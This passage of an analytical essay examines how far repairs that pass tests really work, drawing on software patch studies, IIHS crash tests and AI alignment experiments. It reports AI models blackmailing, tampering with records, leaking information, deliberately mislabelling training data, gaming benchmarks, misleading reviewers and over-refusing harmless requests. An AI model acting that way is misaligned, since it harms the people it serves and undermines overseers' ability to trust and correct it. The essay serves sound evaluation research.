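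Locking items away doesn't fill gaps that every suite shares. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high ones. Its reliability may drop even though it has fewer faults. Suppose a team writes its tests only in English, a fifth of real use is in other languages, and the model fails 5% of the time in those languages. Those failures alone use up the 1% limit, yet the model could pass every English suite the team writes. Prompts sampled from real use would reveal the gap, unless the model recognizes tests and behaves better on them.

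## How many repairs pass the tests and are still wrong: software and car crash tests

How much a pass means after a repair depends on how often repairs that pass are still wrong. People who count each version as one candidate assume such repairs are uncommon, while people who retire every item used for a repair make no assumption about how common they are. The largest counts come from software, where researchers can generate thousands of repairs automatically and check them with little effort.

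### Wrong patches that pass

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet. Each tool takes a faulty program and a test suite that the program partly fails. It looks for statements that run in the failing tests but seldom in the passing ones, and tries small changes to them, called patches, such as adding a condition or swapping one variable for another. The tool runs the suite on each patched program and returns the first one that passes every test.

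Long and Rinard took 69 real defects from eight large open-source programs and tried 16 different ranges of possible changes for each, making 1,104 search spaces. For 45 of the defects, no search space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one, and the most for any defect was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and up to a thousand times. On the programs other than php (the PHP interpreter), the repair tool Prophet in its standard setting found 2,564 passing patches within its time limit of twelve hours per defect, and seven were correct.

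Making a test suite pass without repairing anything is often easy. If a program crashes in code that one failing test runs and almost no other test does, deleting that code can be enough to make the suite pass. Long and Rinard report that Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, was at least as effective as several more elaborate tools. One of those, GenProg, produced 110 passing patches, of which five were correct.

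For php, Prophet found 285 passing patches, of which 18 were correct. That is about 15 wrong patches for each correct one, compared with about 365 for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's suite of 8,471 tests, since every test is another chance to catch a wrong patch. The next largest suite had 773 tests and the smallest had 12. Even one or two more well-chosen tests per defect would have stopped GenProg from producing any patches except its five correct ones.

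Letting the tools try a wider range of changes increased the number of defects with a correct patch in that range from 19 in the standard setting to 24 in the widest. But Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 6 of the 24, compared with 15 of the 19. Of the other 18 defects in the widest setting, a wrong patch passed first for 11, and Prophet ran out of time on 7. One extension, which only allowed more kinds of comparison in the conditions that Prophet could add, raised the number of passing patches outside php from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six.

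Prophet's 15 correct repairs in the standard setting owed a lot to the order in which it tried patches. It had learned from human programmers' patches which kinds of change tend to be correct, and it tried the most probable ones first. SPR, which used hand-written rules of thumb, repaired 11 of the same 19 correctly. The order mattered most where the test suite was weak. If a programmer reviews up to ten passing patches for each defect outside php, Prophet's order yields a correct patch for five defects and random order for about two. For php, where the suite was stronger, the figures are 11 and 10.4.

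This supports giving likely repairs more weight, because Prophet's probabilities came from outside the test suite. But the figure of 15 out of 19 excludes the fifty defects for which the standard search space contained no correct patch, so any patch from that space that passed the tests was wrong, regardless of ranking.

Since Prophet works down a list and stops at the first pass, counting versions gives nearly the right number of candidates. In the standard setting, the first entry that could yield a correct patch was on average about 3,500th on the list for php and 11,400th for the other programs. If the lists had been fixed in advance, allowing for 11,400 candidates at the 1% limit would require about 1,230 items drawn at random from real use, and only php has that many tests.

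The true effective number could be higher or lower. The tools build their lists of candidates partly from the failing tests, so the candidates aren't strictly fixed, but many are near copies of each other and will pass or fail together. Software researchers also call a patch wrong if it mishandles even one legitimate input. This is stricter than the 1% limit, because a program with such a patch might fail far less than 1% of the time.

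### Patches that language models write

Language models can read the bug report and the surrounding code, so they start from a much better guess at the right repair than a tool that tries changes one by one. Researchers often test them on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The benchmark checks each patch with tests that the project's developers wrote and that are hidden from the model.

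*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 of these tasks, a set called TDD-Bench Verified. For each task, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the bug report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patch passed this test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches failed the withheld tests.

The other 220 tasks went into a refinement loop, in which the model was shown the test and its results and could revise its work up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passing patches, of which 14 failed the withheld tests. The share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 21.8% (50 of 229) to 25.5% (64 of 251). For GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 new passing patches were wrong, and the share rose from 33.0% (58 of 176) to 35.9% (71 of 198).

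The new patches were worse than these overall shares suggest. Among patches that passed only after refinement, 64% of Claude's and 59% of GPT-4o's were wrong, about three times and twice their respective shares for first attempts. This is probably partly because refinement covered only tasks where the first attempt had failed. The loop also allowed the model to change the test, which happened in 4 of Claude's 22 new passes and 6 of GPT-4o's. One of Claude's eight correct new passes had already been correct before refinement, and two other patches went from correct to wrong, so the net gain was five correct patches.

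We can calculate an effective number of candidates from these figures. Claude's first attempts ended in a false pass on 11.1% of all 449 tasks, and refinement raised this to 14.3%. If all tasks were alike, 1.3 independent attempts per task would give the same 14.3% rate. For GPT-4o the figure is 1.2 attempts. If false passes are concentrated in certain tasks, it would take more attempts to reach the same rate, because repeated attempts would often produce false passes on the same tasks.

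An effective number of 1.3 is very low for a process with up to 15 rounds, mainly because refinement rarely led to a pass. A developer who needs a pass before release would keep going. If all 220 tasks had ended in a pass, with the same share of wrong patches, Claude's effective number would be 4.7.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test and telling the model only whether it had passed. Claude then produced 14 new passes, of which 8 were wrong, and GPT-4o produced 16, of which 11 were wrong. Fifteen rounds that stop at the first pass have only 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits, so the model could have learned very little about the test, yet more than half of the new passes were wrong. A single test that a model wrote from a bug report is a weak check, and withholding information from the developer can't make it stronger, though it can keep a good test suite reliable.

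In another experiment, the models received the developers' real tests for each bug. Among the patches that passed these tests, 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke other features of the program. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so all these rates may be out of date.

Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, cite work concluding that overfitting has become a smaller problem, and they count a patch as successful if it passes the tests. They found that models did much better when the prompt included the failing tests. On a set of Java bugs, the success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini on a single attempt rose from 15% to 49%. But they judged the patches with the same tests, so it's unclear how much of this gain would carry over to tests the model hadn't seen.

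Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, compared patches that people had checked individually. Ten older tools, all with the same time limit, had produced 819 distinct passing patches, of which 690 (84%) were wrong. RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair, did much better, but 107 of its 170 distinct passing patches (63%) were still wrong.

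Williams and colleagues also tested programs designed to identify wrong patches. The best one caught 87% of the wrong patches from the older tools but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. For most bugs, a programmer would have found a correct patch at least as quickly by choosing patches at random.

### Checking patches that the benchmark accepted

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited 877 patches from three coding agents. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed.

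They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences between an agent's patch and the developers' own. It has a language model write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the project's tests.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check, whereas the agent turned it off in that mode, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted imaginary ones. This is much like teaching a model to accept the tested prompts without teaching it the distinction the tests were about.

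A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct, because bug reports often leave details open. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong. If the 51 uncertain ones were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes mistakes that both checks missed.

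*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted. In one Django task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion had passed. Some of the new tests at first required incidental details of the developers' patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks.

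| Source | Patches | Passing patches checked | Found wrong | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Rinard | GenProg | 110 | 105 | 95% | Researchers' analysis |
| Williams and colleagues | Ten older tools | 819 | 690 | 84% | Researchers' judgement |
| Williams and colleagues | RepairLLaMA | 170 | 107 | 63% | Researchers' judgement |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempts | 229 | 50 | 22% | Withheld tests |
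| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, added by refinement | 22 | 14 | 64% | Withheld tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Three coding agents | 877 | 68 | 8% | All of the project's tests |
| *SWE-ABS* | Coding agents | 11,041 | 2,184 | 20% | Strengthened tests |

Averaging these figures or reading them as a trend would be a mistake, because their sources start from different sets of patches and define "wrong" differently. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 sources on how researchers judge patches, including most of those above, and declined to calculate an overall rate. Even experts often disagree about individual patches. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

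Wu and colleagues instead ask which checks could have influenced the repair. They count a test as held out only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the choice of patch is final.

If the patches are already finished, adding tests can only reject more of them. But if a tool searches for patches using the larger test suite, the new tests also steer the search and use up its time. Opad, a checker that looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. When researchers built it into the repair tool SPR, it led to only one more correct repair.

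A patch that passes a stronger test suite may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the agents' passing patches. Maintainers judge more than correctness, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

Long and Rinard's ratio of hundreds to one doesn't give the odds that a fine-tuned model is unsafe. Their tools try small changes one after another, whereas fine-tuning adjusts many weights together, starting from a model that already handles most situations well. Training a model on one prompt can also change its responses to similar prompts, so the repair may fix more than a patch to a single line of code would, or do more damage. A programmer who knows SymPy can also see from the agent's patch that it skips the check, but nobody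 could spot a flaw like that by looking at a change to a model's weights.

### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front. The test imitates the corner of a car hitting a tree or pole. Such crashes are hard to survive because the impact bypasses the car's main front structure. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side because many cars carry a driver and no passenger.

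At first, 11 of the 13 small SUVs that IIHS tested were rated marginal or poor, according to *IIHS 2013 Toyota RAV4 Poor in Small Overlap Test*. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had since changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

In 2016 IIHS repeated its driver's-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The crash pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

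The 2013 Toyota RAV4 was rated poor on the driver's side, and Toyota repaired the model twice. On cars built after April 2013, it made the steering column more stable and added padding under the footwell carpet, but IIHS's *Small overlap front* records that this didn't improve the result. The 2015 edition of *Small overlap front* explains that Toyota changed the structure of the front end and the passenger compartment on cars built after November 2014. The driver's side then earned a good rating, but the passenger's side remained weak for years. *2018 Toyota RAV4*, on the site CarComplaints, lists that year's model as good on the driver's side and poor on the passenger's.

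Meier (2016), in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*, quotes Toyota as acknowledging that it took immediate steps on the driver's side instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to do this in the short term if it let them protect more drivers sooner. Toyota also said that it was strengthening both sides of cars built on its new platforms, starting with the 2016 Prius. Hyundai went straight to a full redesign of the Tucson. The previous model had been poor in the driver's-side test, and the new one did well on both sides.

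An inspection wouldn't have revealed all the weak cars. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the left and right, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, even though they also crumpled considerably more on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks the makers of these two probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

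Some of the lower ratings had causes other than one-sided repairs. The Buick Encore missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags, though the car's structure held up almost equally well on both sides. The small differences between the two sides of the Tucson and the Honda CR-V could have been normal variation.

Nobody had run the passenger's-side test before the repairs, so there is no direct measure of how much the repairs improved that side. As a rough comparison, four of the seven SUVs were rated good or acceptable on the passenger's side in 2016, compared with two of the 13 on the driver's side in 2013. This suggests that some of the improvement carried over to the passenger's side, but the numbers are small and the models aren't all the same.

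Counting versions gives three candidates for the RAV4. Of the 13 small SUVs in the earlier round, one earned a good rating. At that rate, three independent designs would have about a 21% chance of producing at least one good rating. To reach the three-quarters success rate that manufacturers achieved, each would have needed about 17 independent designs. That number rests on one success in 13, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 700. The estimate also includes cars like the Tucson, whose repairs were general. On the strict view no such number is needed, because a single crash on the passenger side showed that the RAV4's rating was a poor guide to how well it protected passengers.

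IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, which covers 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that manufacturers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where testers strike the other side. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

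IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that cars then needed a good or acceptable rating on that side for the institute's highest award, and that five of seven small SUVs were rated good. Six of eight midsize SUVs were rated good or acceptable, according to FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs* (2018). The seven small SUVs were not the same ones as in 2016, and their makers had had time to prepare, but the results are what one would expect if manufacturers repair what IIHS rates. The RAV4 Prime, a plug-in version, earned a good passenger's-side rating for 2021, based on a test that Toyota conducted, according to IIHS's *2023 Toyota RAV4 Prime*. IIHS now gives each car the lower of its two small overlap ratings, according to its *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid*.

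Once IIHS rated the passenger's side, that crash was no longer a held-out test for cars designed afterwards. The institute had to look elsewhere for untested weaknesses, and it found one in the back seat. For years, every car it tested had earned a good rating in the moderate overlap test. In 2022 IIHS added a rear-seat dummy to that test. *Only Two Small SUVs Earn Good Crash Rating In Updated IIHS Test* (Bruce, 2022) reports that of 15 small SUVs, nine were rated poor and only two good, while the RAV4 was rated acceptable.

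The two sides of a car are largely separate pieces of metal, so a manufacturer can strengthen one without changing the other. A language model uses the same weights for tested and untested prompts, so a repair is more likely to spread to situations the developer never tested. However, IIHS knew to test the passenger's side next, and it is much less obvious what a developer should test next in a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in role-play.

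## How far safety training aimed at known failures reaches

The most detailed public account of repairing a language model comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop Claude models from committing blackmail in staged scenarios. They scored many repairs on the same tests, then scored some of the repaired models on broader audits. Comparing the two sets of results gives an idea of how well those repairs worked beyond the original tests.

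### The blackmail repairs

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. In the blackmail test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which the model could threaten to reveal. The other two give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed a gap in safety training, which was almost entirely chat. Part of their evidence was that scores improved faster when they added software tools and more varied instructions to the chat exercises, even though no exercise required a tool.

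For the obvious first repair, Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenes with the same structure as the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of these scenes, keeping only those in which the AI refused to act unethically. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests.

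Next, the researchers improved the responses by giving the AI an extra instruction while generating the transcripts, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The AI then tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, whereas before it had often just ignored that option. With the best instruction, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data brought it to about 1%.

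The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
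| Near-copies with better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The team also ran automated audits that cover many more kinds of bad behaviour than the three tests. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while training on the advice gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call training on near-copies risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

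Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever committed blackmail in the tests, though it may have recognised that it was being tested. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

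### Equal scores, unequal reach

Training on the large set of near-copies and training on the advice both left misbehaviour at about 1%, so the test results alone give no reason to prefer one model to the other. Counting candidates doesn't distinguish them either, because each model is one version. The team had also learned much the same from the tests before building either model, and the instruction "write more scenes like these" is as short as "write advice for people in ethical dilemmas".

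New test items from the same source wouldn't have separated them either. The model that learned from near-copies of the test scenes had never seen the test scenes themselves, yet it improved on them, because it had overfitted to a type of scene. Suppose that scenes of this type account for a tenth of a model's failures in real use. A repair that prevents 95% of those failures and no others has a reach of 9.5%, but failures will fall by 95% on every new suite of such scenes. A developer who follows the strict rule and retires every item used for repair will still be misled unless the replacements include other kinds of situation.

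In the running example, replacing the items would have been enough because they were a random sample of real use. Nobody can draw a random sample of the situations in which a model might blackmail someone, so developers have to invent scenes, which then share whatever the developers had in mind.

### Choosing training data by its test score

Kutasov and colleagues compared nine versions of the near-copies that differed only in the extra instruction, including one with no instruction. They also tried different transcript filters, recipes for the advice, and kinds of document. Picking the best of these by score on the three tests is selection, even if no version was trained on a test scene.

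Luck probably explains little of the drop from 15% to 3%. If each score came from 1,000 runs, the standard error for a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would be about half a percentage point. By Russo and Zou's formula, the best of nine such models would then look better than it is by at most 1.1 points on average, far less than the 12-point drop.

A more serious concern is that comparing scores on the three tests selects for whatever reduces blackmail, sabotage and framing, and those reductions can be real without extending to anything else, as with the large set of near-copies. If the team had stopped once a training set reached 1%, it could have released that model in good conscience. It looked further because its members already suspected that near-copies would reduce the tested behaviours without fixing their underlying cause.

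The advice also shows that a repair's effect can depend heavily on one detail of the recipe. Claude drafted each dilemma, revised it, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was 1% with the full recipe, 2% without the revision of the dilemmas (a difference within the margin of error), and 19% without the final rewriting of the answers, which is hardly better than with no repair. A second team that had only the description "train on advice about ethical dilemmas" might well have built the 19% version, so a description of the repair should include the final rewriting, which takes only a few more words.

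### How the effect changes with distance

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, material even less like the tests. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than before because these experiments began with a base model that had received only a little general chat training, and they measured only blackmail. The models also did better on a lighter version of the audits.

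OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a less successful attempt at something similar. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training on tasks. OpenAI midtrained one model on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action. It midtrained another on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and a third model skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three, which were about the size of its o4-mini, to reason through mathematics, coding and similar tasks. It left out safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

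On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a safety textbook. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AIs scored about the same. On one of the other two, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better. When the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

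The documents about aligned AIs did help on the remaining chat test, which was about blackmail. If OpenAI had run only that test, its result would have looked like a smaller version of Anthropic's. But part of the gain may have had little to do with whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs, because the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient to both models.

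The two companies used different documents and models. Anthropic trained on its documents and then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning focused on reasoning. It's unclear which of these differences matters most. OpenAI's experiment also wasn't a repair, because nobody chose the documents in response to failures on a particular test. But it shows that a good result close to the training data may not hold further away.

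OpenAI researchers have also reported much wider effects from a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers or teams. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

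Jagadeesh and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a model whose special conversations were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. The gains depended on the rewards. With multi-domain conversations and the original rewards, seven of ten representative tests improved significantly, but none did when the same conversations were rewarded only for general helpfulness.

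This is good evidence that training can spread widely, but each failure may still be far from gone. Treating each test score as the share of acceptable responses, we can calculate what share of the baseline model's failures the health conversations removed:

| Test unrelated to health | Failures without the special training | Failures with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 6.0% | 1.7% | 72% |
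| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 86.4% | 60.0% | 31% |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 40.5% | 33.7% | 17% |

A model that starts with a 10% failure rate needs a reach of 90% to get down to 1%, and none of these figures comes near that. They are impressive for training that concerned only health, but a developer who needs a failure to be rare would have to do much more. Hardly any information from these tests could have shaped the health conversations, however, so the resulting scores need little correction for selection.

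### Other failures in the repaired models

Anthropic has used the methods from the blackmail work in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of harmful behaviour in models from several companies. They created simulated workplaces, had an automated auditor play the people in them, and read the transcripts for failures. For each serious failure they found, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each model.

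One scenario tested whether a research agent would interfere with an experiment it objected to. In another, a company founder tried to hide from investors a payment to himself. A third put the model in an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. In a separate experiment, models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions, and were told that accurate labels would train future models not to refuse.

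| Model | Interfered with the experiment, but disclosed it | Tampered with company records | Sent confidential information outside | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
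| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |

None of these Claude models secretly interfered with the experiment, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. Most models from other companies also tampered with records more often than the Claude models did, and two of them did so in at least 19 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against comparing companies on the labelling results, which look worse for Claude, because the transcripts all concerned refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

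Most of the wrong labels were not honest mistakes. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an accurate label would protect the refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label only 3% of the time. Its accuracy also rose to 92% under the original consequence when clearer instructions defined compliance more strictly.

These numbers don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted their scenarios against certain models, including Opus 4.5. Twenty runs are also so few that a model with no failures in them could still fail up to 14% of the time, by the same calculation that requires 299 clean passes for a limit of 1%.

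The study doesn't show how far the blackmail repairs reach either, because it didn't run the same scenarios on Claude models from before the repairs. Those models might have done much worse. The results do show that the 0% on the original tests doesn't measure how the models behave under pressure in general. They don't show whether the repairs caused any of the new failures. Training a model to reason about ethics might conceivably make it more willing to mislabel a transcript for what it considers a good cause, but comparing released models can't settle that.

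### Repairs by automated researchers

AI agents can now carry out the whole cycle of testing and repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) later reported a larger experiment, which is especially useful here because the researchers recorded every attempt and held out some tests.

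The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and inventing facts, and a small open model that showed each one. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, train the model for about half an hour and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test items. They could read one another's results and build on them.

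The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues report that the agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, from 44 for one failure to 221 for another. The best method for each failure achieved between 26% of the possible improvement, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents were not told about.

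The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose one of the top three methods for further testing. Although that choice adds at most 1.6 bits of selection, they stopped calling the benchmark a final test. For the final test they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and another grades the conversation. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits.

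### Benchmark scores and audit scores

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking. The audits score each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest:

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
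| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The best method against deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the benchmarks. In the audits, it moved the score from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way to a perfect score. Against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads, the figures were 79% on the benchmarks and 86% in the audits, so the benchmarks were a fair guide to the audit result. The two scales measure different things, so a gap between the percentages isn't necessarily overfitting. But nobody could have told from the benchmark scores that the repair for prompt injection would carry over so much better than the one for deception.

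In both cases, the winning method and the median method performed almost the same in the audits. The agents may have spent the second half of their effort on improvements that didn't carry over to the audits. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't rule out a small continued improvement, and they leave the question open.

Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When one team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and almost none of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

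The agents saw only scores, not test items, but their repairs were specific to one benchmark. This is a problem for any correction that counts only the information taken from the tests. The agents could have aimed at the benchmark's general style knowing only its name, because these benchmarks are public and Claude may have read about them. Scores are also enough to steer a search towards whatever works on one type of prompt.

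By contrast, the transcript count is far too strict for runs where the agents used several benchmarks. With three benchmarks of 200 items each, about the average size, each attempt reveals up to 23 bits, and 150 attempts reveal about 3,400. At 69 items per bit, the formula from the running example would require about 240,000 items before anyone could trust a clean pass. Yet the held-out results show that the agents had found repairs that worked on other tests. Counting 150 versions would have been more accurate for these runs, but badly wrong for the runs with a single benchmark.

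### Cheating and other side effects

An automated monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. This is pure selection, since each rerun adds a candidate without improving the method. Ten attempts copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the agents' plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

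The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this risk grows with optimisation, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. It also warns that models with shared weights and training may make correlated mistakes. In this experiment, the held-out benchmarks and audits offer some protection, because a method that only fooled the monitor would probably not have improved results on them.

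A smaller study in the same paper lacked that protection. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 training sets. The best one achieved 65% of the possible improvement in the Petri audits, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on these audits, which had been the final test in the main experiment.

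Refusing more requests was the easiest way for the agents to raise a safety score. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them at least partly because the model had become too ready to refuse harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission was among these, with a score more than twice that of the best one they accepted.

### Testing close to the failure

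A developer who has repaired a jailbreak needs to check that the model now refuses other versions of the same harmful request and still answers harmless requests that look similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests both. It uses 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real help with a harmful request. For each case, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful purpose, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests, half with a similar structure and half with some of the same words.

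They used the test on four methods of activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs but not its weights. The results for Gemma 4B, a small Google model, show how much the methods differed. The fourth column, calculated from the first set of scores, gives the share of the original failures on these harmful prompts that each method removed. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

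| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Share of failures removed | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | – | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 58% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 85% | −4.0 |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 84% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49% | −0.5 |

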